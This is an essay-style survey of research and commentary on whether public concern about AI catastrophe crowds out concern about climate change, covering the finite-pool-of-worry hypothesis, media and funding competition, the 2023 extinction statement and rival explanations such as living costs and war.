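# Does concern about AI catastrophe crowd out concern about climate change?

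## What crowding out means and where the idea comes from

Crowding out happens when growing concern about one issue reduces the concern, news coverage, money or political effort that another receives. Some climate advocates, and some critics of talk about AI risk, argue that warnings of an AI catastrophe have this effect on climate change. Others reply that being alarmed by one large threat makes people readier to be alarmed by another (crowding in), or that climate change lost ground for reasons unrelated to AI. This dispute about cause and effect is separate from the question of which danger deserves more effort. If news coverage of climate change falls in the same year that coverage of AI rises, AI may be the reason, but so may a war, an election or a jump in energy prices. Crowding out has occurred only if climate change would have received more concern, coverage, money or effort had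 people been less concerned about AI.

AI catastrophe, or existential risk from AI, is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, for example by escaping human control. For years the idea circulated mainly among a few computer scientists, philosophers and donors. It reached a much wider public in 2023, when leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk and the British government invited other governments to a summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems. By 2026 heads of government were taking public positions on it and pollsters were asking voters about it. Climate change has been the subject of an international treaty since 1992 and of opinion polls for even longer, so any effect of concern about AI would be on an issue many people had already made up their minds about.

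### The finite pool of worry

The usual psychological argument for crowding out is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. Accounts of its origin differ. The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term in 1991. An article for general readers, *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, credits the Princeton psychologist Elke Weber in 2006. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces the hypothesis to a book chapter Weber published in 1997.

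Linville and Fischer supplied the premise that emotional resources are limited. They asked people whether they would rather have pairs of emotionally significant events, some good and some bad, happen together or apart. People generally preferred to spread them out over time. The proposed explanation was that coping with an event uses up emotional capacity, which then recovers, so a second blow is easier to bear after a pause. Later authors cite this work for the stronger claim that a person who becomes more afraid of one hazard becomes less afraid of another, but a preference about the timing of gains and losses cannot establish that.

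The chapter, Weber's *Perception and expectation of climate change* (some listings give the publisher's date as 1998), is about how farmers perceive climate change and adapt to it. Weber later cited it for a related idea, the single action bias. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change one thing, such as their irrigation or the way they priced their crops, and then stop, as though the first step had relieved their worry. In crowding out, worry fades because a new threat has arrived, not because the person has acted.

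The argument most relevant to climate change comes from Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Weber distinguished a fast, emotional way of processing risk, which learns from experience, from a slow, analytic one, which uses statistics. When the two conflict, people usually follow the emotional one, and they take no precautions if they feel no alarm. Global warming causes little alarm because it is gradual and abstract. In this early version of the argument, Weber cautioned that making global warming more frightening might crowd out worry about other risks, if people have only a finite pool of worry. She advised scientists and policy makers to consider the whole portfolio of risks that they wanted the public to keep in mind.

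Weber's evidence came from a study of Argentine farmers, *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004). The farmers received maps and cropping histories for two pieces of land and decided what to plant in each lot. They then saw a seasonal forecast of La Niña conditions, which in that region mean a dry spring, and made the same decisions again. Both times they rated their worry about four risks from 0 to 10. After the forecast, average worry about weather and climate rose from 7.5 to 8.4, while worry about the political situation fell from 8.6 to 8.1, although nothing about politics had changed. In each round, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

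These results are weak support for a general law, since only 14 farmers took part. The fall in political worry was half a point and met only a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.10, rather than the customary 0.05). With 14 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to meet the customary threshold. No comparison group repeated the exercise without a forecast, so the ratings may have changed simply because the farmers were answering a second time. The other two ratings also fit the hypothesis poorly. Worry about the price of seed and fertiliser rose from 4.7 to 6.5, twice the increase in climate worry, and worry about crop prices rose slightly, from 8.1 to 8.3. The four averages add up to 28.9 before the forecast and 31.3 after it. Such ratings are a crude measure of total worry, but their sum should not have risen if the farmers had a fixed pool of worry.

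Weber's 2006 account of the experiment does not give the number of farmers or how much their worry about input prices rose. In her other example, Americans' fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to have reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. She offered this as an illustration and cited no data. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), Weber and her co-authors wrote that there was no conclusive empirical evidence for the hypothesis and set out to test it on the COVID-19 pandemic.

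The theory also leaves it unclear how strongly AI catastrophe should draw on such a pool. Nobody has lived through one, and Weber argues that people feel less about a danger they know only from experts' descriptions than about one they have experienced. But she also reviewed research showing that people dread hazards most when they seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and feel uneasy about hazards that are new and poorly understood. AI catastrophe fits that description better than slow warming does. A person may therefore rate AI catastrophe as a grave danger in a survey but feel very little about it, in which case they would have little new worry to displace their existing worries.

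### Attention and the spread of fear

Worry is a feeling, and attention is what a person is thinking, reading or talking about. Sisco and colleagues distinguish the finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention, the hypothesis that more attention to one threat means less to others. The attention hypothesis is easier to believe, since a day has a fixed number of hours and a front page has a fixed amount of room. Its implications are also milder, because someone who has read about nothing but AI for a month may have hardly thought about the climate and still be just as worried about it when a pollster asks.

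Affect generalisation is the idea that fear of one threat spreads to others, the reverse of what a finite pool of worry predicts. Ekinci and Van Lange describe it as worry about one issue raising people's general level of worry. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, a study of 31 European countries, describes a narrower version in which fear spreads to related threats. If the broad version is right, any new fear should raise climate worry at least a little. If the narrow version is right, fear of AI should raise it only if people see the two threats as similar, perhaps because both are global and man-made, and it is far from obvious that most people do.

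| If concern about AI catastrophe rises | Worry about climate change | Attention to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | No direct prediction; falls if attention follows worry |
| Finite pool of attention | No direct prediction; may stay the same | Falls |
| Affect generalisation | Rises | No direct prediction; rises if attention follows worry |

The first and third rows contradict each other about worry. The second is compatible with either, so climate change could lose attention while people worry about it as much as before, or more.

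Crowding in can also happen without fear spreading. *Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a "worry budget" with a process in which a person who concludes that one threat needs a strong, centralised response becomes more likely to conclude the same about another. A voter might come to favour strict regulation of AI companies and, by the same reasoning, of oil companies, without worrying more about either.

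The European study uses a model from ecology to tell competition from mutual reinforcement. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe animal populations that compete for food or help one another to grow. If *C* stands for worry about climate change and *A* for worry about AI, a simple equation of this type is

*dC/dt = C (r − aC + bA)*

The left-hand side is the rate at which climate worry changes, *r* is its growth rate when both worries are small, and *a*, which is positive, measures how far climate worry limits its own growth. If *b* is negative, worry about AI reduces climate worry, as a finite pool implies, and if *b* is positive, worry about AI increases it, as affect generalisation implies. A second equation describes the effect of climate worry on worry about AI. The two effects need not match, so worry about AI could reduce climate worry even if climate worry had no effect on worry about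 AI. The study covers worries about the environment, the economy, safety, social issues and immigration between 2012 and 2019, before AI catastrophe was a public issue.

Testing this model requires data that follow concern over time. These are harder to get than a single survey, but a single survey can mislead. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, describe earlier research on 539 British people aged 16 to 24, in which those who worried often about climate change also worried often about the economy, politics, the pandemic and their relationships. Some people worry more than others about everything, and a large pool of worry can still be finite, so this result does not refute the finite pool hypothesis. The hypothesis is about how one person's worries change when a new one arrives, which a single survey does not show. The same objection applies to the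 negative correlations among the Argentine farmers. To separate the hypotheses, researchers have to follow the same people through a change, or raise concern about one threat in a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group left alone.

### Four levels at which crowding out could occur

The psychological hypotheses deal with individuals, but many complaints about AI concern institutions. Crowding out could occur at four levels, each with a different scarce resource.

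*Personal worry* is how worried people feel about a threat, which researchers measure mainly through surveys. The dispute is over whether people have a limited amount of worry.

*Media attention* is the space and time that news organisations and social media users give to an issue. An editor who assigns a reporter to AI for the week cannot send that reporter to a climate conference, but AI stories may just as easily replace stories about smartphones or the stock market.

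A foundation has a limited amount to give each year, so a grant it moves from climate to AI is a loss to climate work. The total amount donated is less fixed, because AI risk can attract donors who would never have given to climate groups.

*Political capital* is the limited time, goodwill and bargaining power that politicians and advocates can use on an issue. A legislature has only so many sitting days, and a minister can call in a favour only once. Even with these limits, attention to AI may displace some third issue rather than climate change.

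A change at one level need not appear at another. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain before and during the pandemic and found their ratings of the seriousness of climate change almost unchanged, while the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Similarly, a foundation could move its whole climate budget to AI without voters becoming less worried about the climate.

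### Seriousness and salience

Surveys of public concern use two kinds of question, and the answers can move in different directions. "How worried are you about climate change?" measures seriousness. People rate each issue separately, so worry about AI and worry about climate change can both rise. "What is the most important problem facing the country?" measures salience, meaning how prominent an issue is relative to others. If each person may name only one problem, the shares add up to 100%, so one answer can gain only if others lose. Suppose 10% of people name climate change and 1% name AI, and a year later 5% name climate change and 6% name AI. Climate change has lost half its salience, yet everyone in the sample may be as worried about it as before.

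British surveys of young people show how much the two measures can differ. Ogunbode and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 children and teenagers aged 8 to 16, in which three in five said they worried about how climate change would affect their lives. They also cite a 2025 poll of 2,307 people aged 16 to 29, in which climate and environmental concerns came last of 13 possible sources of anxiety, well behind money, pressure at work and job security. The age groups differ, so the two results do not show a decline. They are compatible, since a person can take a threat seriously and still be more anxious about other things.

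For climate campaigners, a loss of salience may be more damaging than a loss of perceived seriousness, because voters who are very worried about climate change but choose candidates on other grounds give politicians little reason to act. AI can reduce the salience of climate change without making people think it is less serious, so a poll showing that people are as worried as ever does not refute the claim that AI has pushed climate change aside.

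## The case that AI risk takes from climate change

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such ...". Critics immediately noticed that the statement did not name climate change, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

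Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist, argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. "Catastrophic climate change, not mentioned in the statement, has very likely already begun," they wrote, whereas most of the signatories seemed to think that runaway AI was some way off. Otherwise, they reasoned, the company heads who signed would have shut down their data centres. They did not claim that fear of AI had already reduced support for tackling climate change. They objected to the order of priorities, and most wanted higher priority for AI's more immediate dangers, such as greater inequality and the concentration of power.

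Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar objection in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She thought it misleading to put AI extinction "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", because those already affect millions of people and extinction by AI is hypothetical. The signatories had compared it to nuclear war and pandemics, not climate change. Luccioni also called their statement "a misdirection of public attention away from what matters", but her examples of what matters were data consent, the legality of AI systems and the false information they produce, not climate change.

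The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no reason for leaving climate change out of the statement. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained what AI had in common with nuclear war and pandemics. He said that nuclear scientists had discussed the atomic bomb before anyone built one, and that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. Climate change, which has been building up for decades, fits this pattern less well, but Hendrycks did not say that this was why he left it out. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), he kept the statement short because the signatories disagreed about what the threat would look like and how to stop it, and he did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". That explains why the statement proposed no policies, but not why it omitted climate change, which would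 have added only two words. Some supporters guessed that naming climate change would have made the statement look partisan in the United States, or that climate campaigners would have resented the comparison.

Some people who work on climate signed the statement despite the omission, including Bill McKibben, one of the best-known American climate campaigners, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Presumably neither expected the statement to do their cause much harm.

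### Hinton's comparison

Earlier, on 5 May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. He also said he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk too. Fortune (2023) printed the whole remark but introduced it with a summary that left out both the qualification and the "might": "Even the threat of climate change doesn't compare to A.I."

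In the Reuters report that the South China Morning Post carried, Hinton also said that it is easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but he saw no such obvious answer for AI. This is a reason to put more thought into AI, but not to put less effort into climate change, where the difficulty is acting on a remedy that everyone knows. Critics fear that when a famous scientist calls a new danger more urgent, people will give the old one lower priority, whatever else the scientist says.

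### Why attention to extinction might cost climate change

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, gives the fullest version of the argument. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers in Montreal and at Google, wrote that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. The researchers concluded that making extinction from AI a global priority "seems likely to distract our attention from other more pressing matters ...". They listed climate change first among those matters, ahead of nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

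Richards and colleagues compare extinction by a rogue AI to extinction by an asteroid. They think governments are right to spend little on deflecting asteroids, even though asteroids have caused mass extinctions before and a large one could wipe out humanity. In their view, an impact is improbable, and a major effort to prevent one would divert resources from problems such as climate change. They consider extinction by a rogue AI improbable too, and would treat it the same way. The analogy won't persuade someone who thinks a rogue AI is fairly likely to cause extinction, so whether attention to AI is wasted depends on how large the risk is. Attention to AI could still be taken from climate change whatever the size of the risk, because news coverage of a real danger takes up as much space as coverage of a false one.

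Richards and colleagues also explain why extinction might be an unusually strong competitor. A common way to rank dangers is to multiply the probability of each, *p*, by the harm it would do, *L*. If *L* is finite for climate change but someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, then

*p*(AI) × ∞ > *p*(climate) × *L*(climate)

for any probability of AI extinction above zero. However certain and severe climate change becomes, it can never come out ahead. The authors compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

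Few people who worry about AI reason with infinities, but a milder version of the argument uses finite numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. A donor who accepted those figures, and cared mainly about preventing such catastrophes, would have a reason to favour work on AI risk even if climate change were sure to kill millions. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla quoted by Vice, asked why a problem should need to be an existential risk "in order to matter". Raji was not writing about climate change, but her question matters to climate campaigners because climate change will rank low if the possibility of extinction becomes the test of a global priority.

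Richards and colleagues argue that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on the known harms of AI itself, such as surveillance and biased software, but that work on these harms does not weaken efforts against extinction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI systems, was also writing about AI's existing harms when she warned in October 2023 that treating hypothetical extinction as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

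The distraction argument began mainly as a dispute within AI policy, and extending it to climate change needs further support. People who worry about biased software and people who worry about rogue AI approach the same regulators, apply to many of the same funders and speak to the same technology reporters. Climate change has its own treaty, ministries and specialist journalists, so it is harder for concern about AI to draw attention or resources away from it.

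### Three complaints that critics often combine

Climate advocates have at least three separate complaints about AI:

- Talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from climate change.
- Hype about AI does so, for example when people expect AI to solve the climate problem and put off cutting emissions.
- Data centres use large amounts of energy, much of it from fossil fuels, and so make climate change worse.

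Only the first complaint is that concern about AI catastrophe crowds out concern about climate change. Hype could delay climate policy even if nobody had ever feared extinction, and a data centre's carbon emissions don't depend on whether people fear AI. Fear of AI might even reduce emissions while taking attention from the climate, if it led governments to restrict data centres.

People can make one of these complaints without accepting the others. Richards and colleagues, who thought talk of extinction would distract from climate change, called AI's emissions in 2023 "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. Luccioni, by contrast, pointed out that Google's electricity-related emissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether large language models were responsible. An article in Physics World combines the complaints about hype and energy, arguing that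 data centres run mostly on fossil fuels and that nobody needs AI to solve climate change because the solutions have been known for decades.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued that extinction talk distracts the public and regulators from AI's present harms, including "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption". On this view, people lose sight of AI's own contribution to global warming, though they might care as much as before about coal plants and cars.

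By 2026 AI was far more prominent than in 2023, but the exact complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from climate change was still hard to find. Of six statements from 2025 and 2026 that discuss AI and climate change together, only one clearly makes it. In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* (2026), the environmental writer Margi Prideaux describes a community gathering a few weeks after floods in Nepal and Tibet. Some people there had probably never heard of the floods. Others were crowding around a phone to look at a meme that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at 10 percent. People are dying in a climate catastrophe already under way, Prideaux writes, and "still we're more captivated by the imagined apocalypse of AI". The anecdote illustrates the fear well, but without the meme her neighbours might have talked about something else unrelated to the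 climate.

In *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis*, Alice Heiman (2026) comes close to claiming that concern about AI catastrophe crowds out concern about climate change. She argues that people who can imagine only an AI utopia or human extinction fail to act on today's problems. But she blames hope as much as fear, and her title is aimed at people who hope AI will solve the climate crisis.

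The other four make different points:

- Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, ranked climate change above "science fiction" predictions about AI in the Irish Examiner's *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions* (2025). A ranking does not imply that either concern displaces the other.
- The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad (2026), in *AI/ML climate magic?*, was worried about the carbon footprint of data centres, and about careless use of AI leading to poor decisions on how to adapt to a changing climate.
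- An article in a Malaysian newspaper, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), introduces the two as frightening threats of human making, one of which "has raced to the forefront of the global conversation". That describes AI's rise without blaming it for a fall in concern about climate change.
- The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, had called AI a bigger priority than climate change. Hopkins stood by that but admitted that the statement was too broad and, like Hinton, added a qualification: climate change should not take a back seat.

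None of the six is the official position of a climate organisation. Campaigners may still privately have this fear, or may find data centre emissions easier to campaign on.

### The argument in premises

The conclusion that AI risk takes from climate change rests on three premises. Critics usually state the first two and leave the third unspoken.

| Step | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: People and institutions have limited worry, attention, money and political capital for large threats. | *Whether a new worry reduces worry about climate: recession, pandemic and war* |
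| Premise 2: AI risk draws on the same people and institutions as climate change. | *Whether donors have moved money from climate to AI risk*; *Whether AI risk uses up climate's political capital* |
| Premise 3: New resources, and losses to other issues, do not cover everything that AI risk gains. | *The case that concerns add up, or that something else displaced climate*; *What experiments and polls show about AI risk and climate concern*; *Whether AI has taken climate's place in the news* |
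| Conclusion: Part of what AI risk gains comes from climate change. | *What the evidence supports* |

The second premise largely determines how big the effect could be. Suppose climate change fills 2% of the news and AI risk grows from nothing to 1%. If AI risk takes space from every other subject in proportion, climate coverage falls only to 1.98%. If editors instead keep a fixed amount of space for threats to humanity, and climate change had all of it, climate coverage falls by half, to 1%. Critics who expect serious damage have to assume something like the second case.

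There is some support for this premise. Besides McKibben and Robock, the signatories of the 2023 statement included Bill Gates, a major investor in climate technology, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Both have to divide their money or time among many causes. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* encourages climate researchers to reconsider their priorities and consider working with the AI safety community, which would take up some of their time. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that a lack of political will holds back progress on both problems more than a lack of technical solutions does. Dahlgren does not say that the two compete, but they might if both depend on the same politicians being willing to confront large companies. The overlap of people could also help efforts on climate change if those who take up one cause bring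 allies to the other.

The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Imagine a foundation that gives $40 million a year to climate work, $10 million to AI risk and $50 million to everything else, and then doubles its AI budget. Climate groups still receive $40 million if the foundation's endowment has grown enough to cover the increase, or if the trustees cut their arts programme to pay for it. But climate groups may still have lost out, because the trustees might have given them the extra $10 million if they weren't funding AI work.

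## The case that concerns add up, or that something else displaced climate

People who doubt that concern about AI risk reduces concern about climate change give two reasons. Some think that concern about one danger leaves concern about another intact, or even strengthens it. Others think that living costs, war and partisan conflict, rather than AI, displaced climate change. These views are in tension, because anyone who says that inflation displaced climate change accepts that issues compete. A person could still hold both if voters can take on a new worry without worrying less about climate change, but can treat only a few issues as top priorities.

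### A complaint that people make selectively

Some people who fear extinction from AI argue that limited attention is not their critics' real objection, because critics rarely use the distraction argument about anything else. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to discuss police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption, or health care reform because it distracts from climate change, yet almost nobody says so. Those who make this argument suspect a rivalry over status, in which critics who dislike the people warning of extinction do not want them to gain respect or influence for their other opinions.

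Health care is a poor example, because climate advocates did blame it for holding up climate legislation. In 2009 the US Congress was considering both health reform and a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Lerer (2009), in *Climate Bill May Fall by the Wayside*, described health care as "absorbing all the bandwidth on Capitol Hill". After the climate bill failed, Frank O'Donnell of the campaign group Clean Air Watch told PBS NewsHour's *What Killed Obama's Energy Bill Plans?* (2010) that the biggest cause was that the administration "spent most of its political capital on health care". A lobbyist for the League of Conservation Voters similarly complained to Samuel (2010), in *How Prospects Cooled for U.S. Global Warming Bill*, about "getting in the queue behind health care".

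In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) rejected the explanation that health reform displaced the climate bill. She found that the president and Congress did a great deal of work on both bills over the 15 months to spring 2010. The climate bill moved faster in 2009, and Obama was rounding up House votes for it months before he did the same for health reform. But it lacked Republican support. Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it, so unlike health reform, it could not pass on Democratic votes alone.

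Skocpol allowed that the health reform and climate bills might have competed for short periods in particular committees. But a short delay can matter. The Senate passed health reform on Christmas Eve 2009, and within a month the Democrats had lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, a loss she considers one of the worst blows to the climate bill.

Conservationists have also complained that climate change draws attention away from biodiversity. Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, tested this on eight British and American newspapers. Climate change rose from a median of 0.26% of articles before 2007 to 1.38% afterwards, while biodiversity stayed at about 0.51% throughout. At the US National Science Foundation, however, climate change's share of funding rose to 8.11% in 2010, while biodiversity's stopped growing in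 2004 and stayed at about 0.65%. Veríssimo and colleagues took this as a sign that climate change may be overshadowing biodiversity. But both shares had grown for years before 2004, so the rise of climate change does not by itself explain why biodiversity funding levelled off.

So the distraction argument is more common than its opponents suggest. Even if people applied it only to AI, that would be evidence about their motives and would not make the argument false. A critic who resents AI safety researchers may still be right that they take up a minister's time. But uneven use of the argument does suggest that many critics did not reach their conclusion by reasoning from a general limit on attention, so their confidence is little evidence for such a limit.

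A stronger position, from 2025, is that claims that one concern distracts from another should be presumed false until someone shows otherwise. Its defence includes two concessions: focus can be limited, especially in politics, and anyone with a fixed budget for reducing risks has to choose which ones to address. These exceptions cover much of what climate advocates fear. The presumption is most plausible for personal worry and weakest for foundations and legislatures.

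### What happened to AI's present harms

Nearly all the evidence that concerns add up comes from a dispute within AI policy between people in AI ethics, who work on present harms such as biased software, and people in AI safety, who work on extreme risks. In December 2023 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to AI safety, checked whether that year's surge of interest in extinction risk from AI had hurt work on present harms. Grunewald looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and at parallels with environmentalism.

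Most of these indicators held steady or rose. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Prominent critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding their organisations. In a statistical model of search data, most effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in AI extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. The British government's AI summit was an exception, as three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction.

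Grunewald called each of these strands of evidence weak. The search model relies on the unlikely assumption that only general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities in spring 2023 might not have been visible by December. The check is now mainly a historical record of the first few months after extinction became a mainstream topic.

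Later authors have relied on it heavily. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has the four effects listed in the table below. The second is that if it does, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

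| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Assessment by Swoboda and colleagues | Relevance to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment in it | Investment soared, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better | Bears on data centre emissions, not on concern about the climate |
| Technology executives dominate debate on AI policy | Executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful | Slight, since climate policy has its own forums |
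| AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Little evidence, and alarming the public would invite regulation | Slight, except where it hides AI's own emissions |
| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Considerable, since all bills compete for legislative time |

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always zero-sum. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their evidence that concern about extinction can increase attention to other risks is Grunewald's check, so the two are not independent findings. The California example also works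 less well for climate change, because a bill that the governor vetoes takes up as much of the legislature's time as one that becomes law.

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out why the effect could go either way. Suppose *A* is the attention that AI safety receives, *B* the attention that AI ethics receives, and *C* their total. Then any change in *B* is

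*ΔB = ΔC − ΔA*

If the total is fixed, *ΔC* is zero and every gain for AI safety is an equal loss for AI ethics. But alarm about extinction may make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally. If AI safety gains ten news stories a month, AI ethics gains two if the total rises by twelve, but loses three if the total rises by only seven. Häggström concludes that only data can settle the matter. He cites Grunewald's check and a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling AI ethics problems, but he thinks neither study is conclusive.

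Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, also noticed that people in AI ethics often asked the AI safety side to be quieter, but he found few requests in the other direction. Requests from the safety side may have been less public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety advocates have long worried that campaigning on everyday concerns such as jobs would push extinction off the agenda, but some now hope that those concerns will draw people towards the issue of extinction.

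Arvind Narayanan, one of three authors who objected in 2023 that the statement on extinction left out climate change, later changed his mind. In 2025, when survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce worry about AI's present harms, he wrote that "I was wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the coalitions of advocates who influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

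Some AI safety supporters dispute that last point, because they think their association with AI ethics made the Trump administration hostile to the word "safety" and unwilling to listen to them. If they are right, two causes can damage each other without competing for attention, because politicians who dislike one refuse to listen to supporters of the other. Climate change is a partisan issue in the United States, so a close association between AI safety groups and climate groups may hurt the AI safety groups more.

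### From AI's present harms to climate change

Narayanan's distinction between a voter's opinion and a coalition's influence also applies to climate policy. Häggström's equation applies too, if *B* stands for attention to climate change and *C* for attention to large threats in general. It is less clear that alarm about AI increases *C*. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may well go on to read about other dangers of AI, but has no particular reason to read about climate change.

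The argument that concerns add up because they share remedies hardly carries over from the risks of AI to climate change. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asks why people should not care about both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI, since good regulation has to deal with both. He grants that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to tackle the two together. A rule that makes AI companies test their systems might catch both bias and dangerous capabilities, but it would do nothing about emissions from cars or cement works. Limits on data centres are one of the few measures that could help with both AI risk and climate change.

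Climate change also has its own institutions, which protect it from losing much to AI risk but make it unlikely to gain much either.

Another reason the evidence on AI's present harms may not reassure climate advocates is that AI concerns that reinforce one another may together take more space from other subjects. Those who say that one AI concern helps another often point out that stories about police corruption and police incompetence can increase together, at the expense of unrelated subjects such as the property market. In the case of AI, climate change is one of those unrelated subjects. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a week, and its stories about AI catastrophe rise from one to four while its stories about AI's present harms rise from two to five. All other subjects, including climate change, then have six fewer stories between them.

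Grunewald recognised that attention to extinction might be drawn from areas unrelated to AI, and that the *Noema* article discussed in the previous section differed from most critics by making its claim about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 2023 check is a good reason to doubt that AI safety starved AI ethics, but it did not measure attention to any of these three topics, so it gives little reason to think that climate change was unaffected.

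### Living costs, war and partisan conflict

The other reply is that climate change has become less salient, but for reasons other than concern about AI. People who disagree about climate policy give similar explanations. *The Climate Crisis Clashed With Affordability*, a column critical of "climate alarmists", argues that campaigners convinced people that climate change is a serious problem but failed to get them to accept the expense, especially after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up living costs. *The Climate Crisis Clashed With Affordability, and Affordability Won* (2025) cites YouGov polls in which the share of respondents naming climate and the environment as their most important issue fell from 14% in early 2020 to 6% in late 2025, when 25% named inflation.

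An environmental advocate writing in the Canadian Climate Institute's *Think concern for climate change is passe?* says that other issues have displaced climate change for now. Canadians' main worries were the cost of living (66%), the economy (39%) and health care (35%), yet nearly two-thirds still considered climate change a "major crisis". Medill on the Hill reported a similar pattern in the United States. In a survey from autumn 2025, 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, but even liberal Democrats gave it only middling weight in deciding how to vote.

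High living costs can hurt climate policy by competing for attention, as AI might, and by making people less willing to pay for cleaner energy. A family that cannot afford its heating bill may oppose a carbon tax even if it thinks about the climate often. Fear of AI catastrophe has no comparable effect on household budgets.

War and foreign threats may seem more urgent than climate change. The Washington Examiner's *Thuning down the heat*, an opinion piece by a critic of climate alarm, cites a Swedish survey in which climate and the environment became young people's top issue in 2019. Geopolitical conflict replaced it in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Voters in Canada's 2025 election were preoccupied with living costs and threats from the United States, according to The Daily Climate's *Climate change fades in Canadian election as voters prioritize economy*.

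In partisan conflict, politicians can also push an issue down the agenda deliberately. IASS Potsdam's *Tough times, tough conversations* (2026) notes that climate policy was largely absent from debate before Germany's 2025 election, and partly attributes the declining prominence of climate science to far-right campaigns. Supporters of climate action can have a similar effect by talking about it less. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that when Democrats play down climate change, they lose momentum and signal that it is unimportant. *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (Riccardi, McDermott and Willingham, 2026) names affordability, Israel and opposition to Trump as the issues that have eclipsed climate in the party's campaigns.

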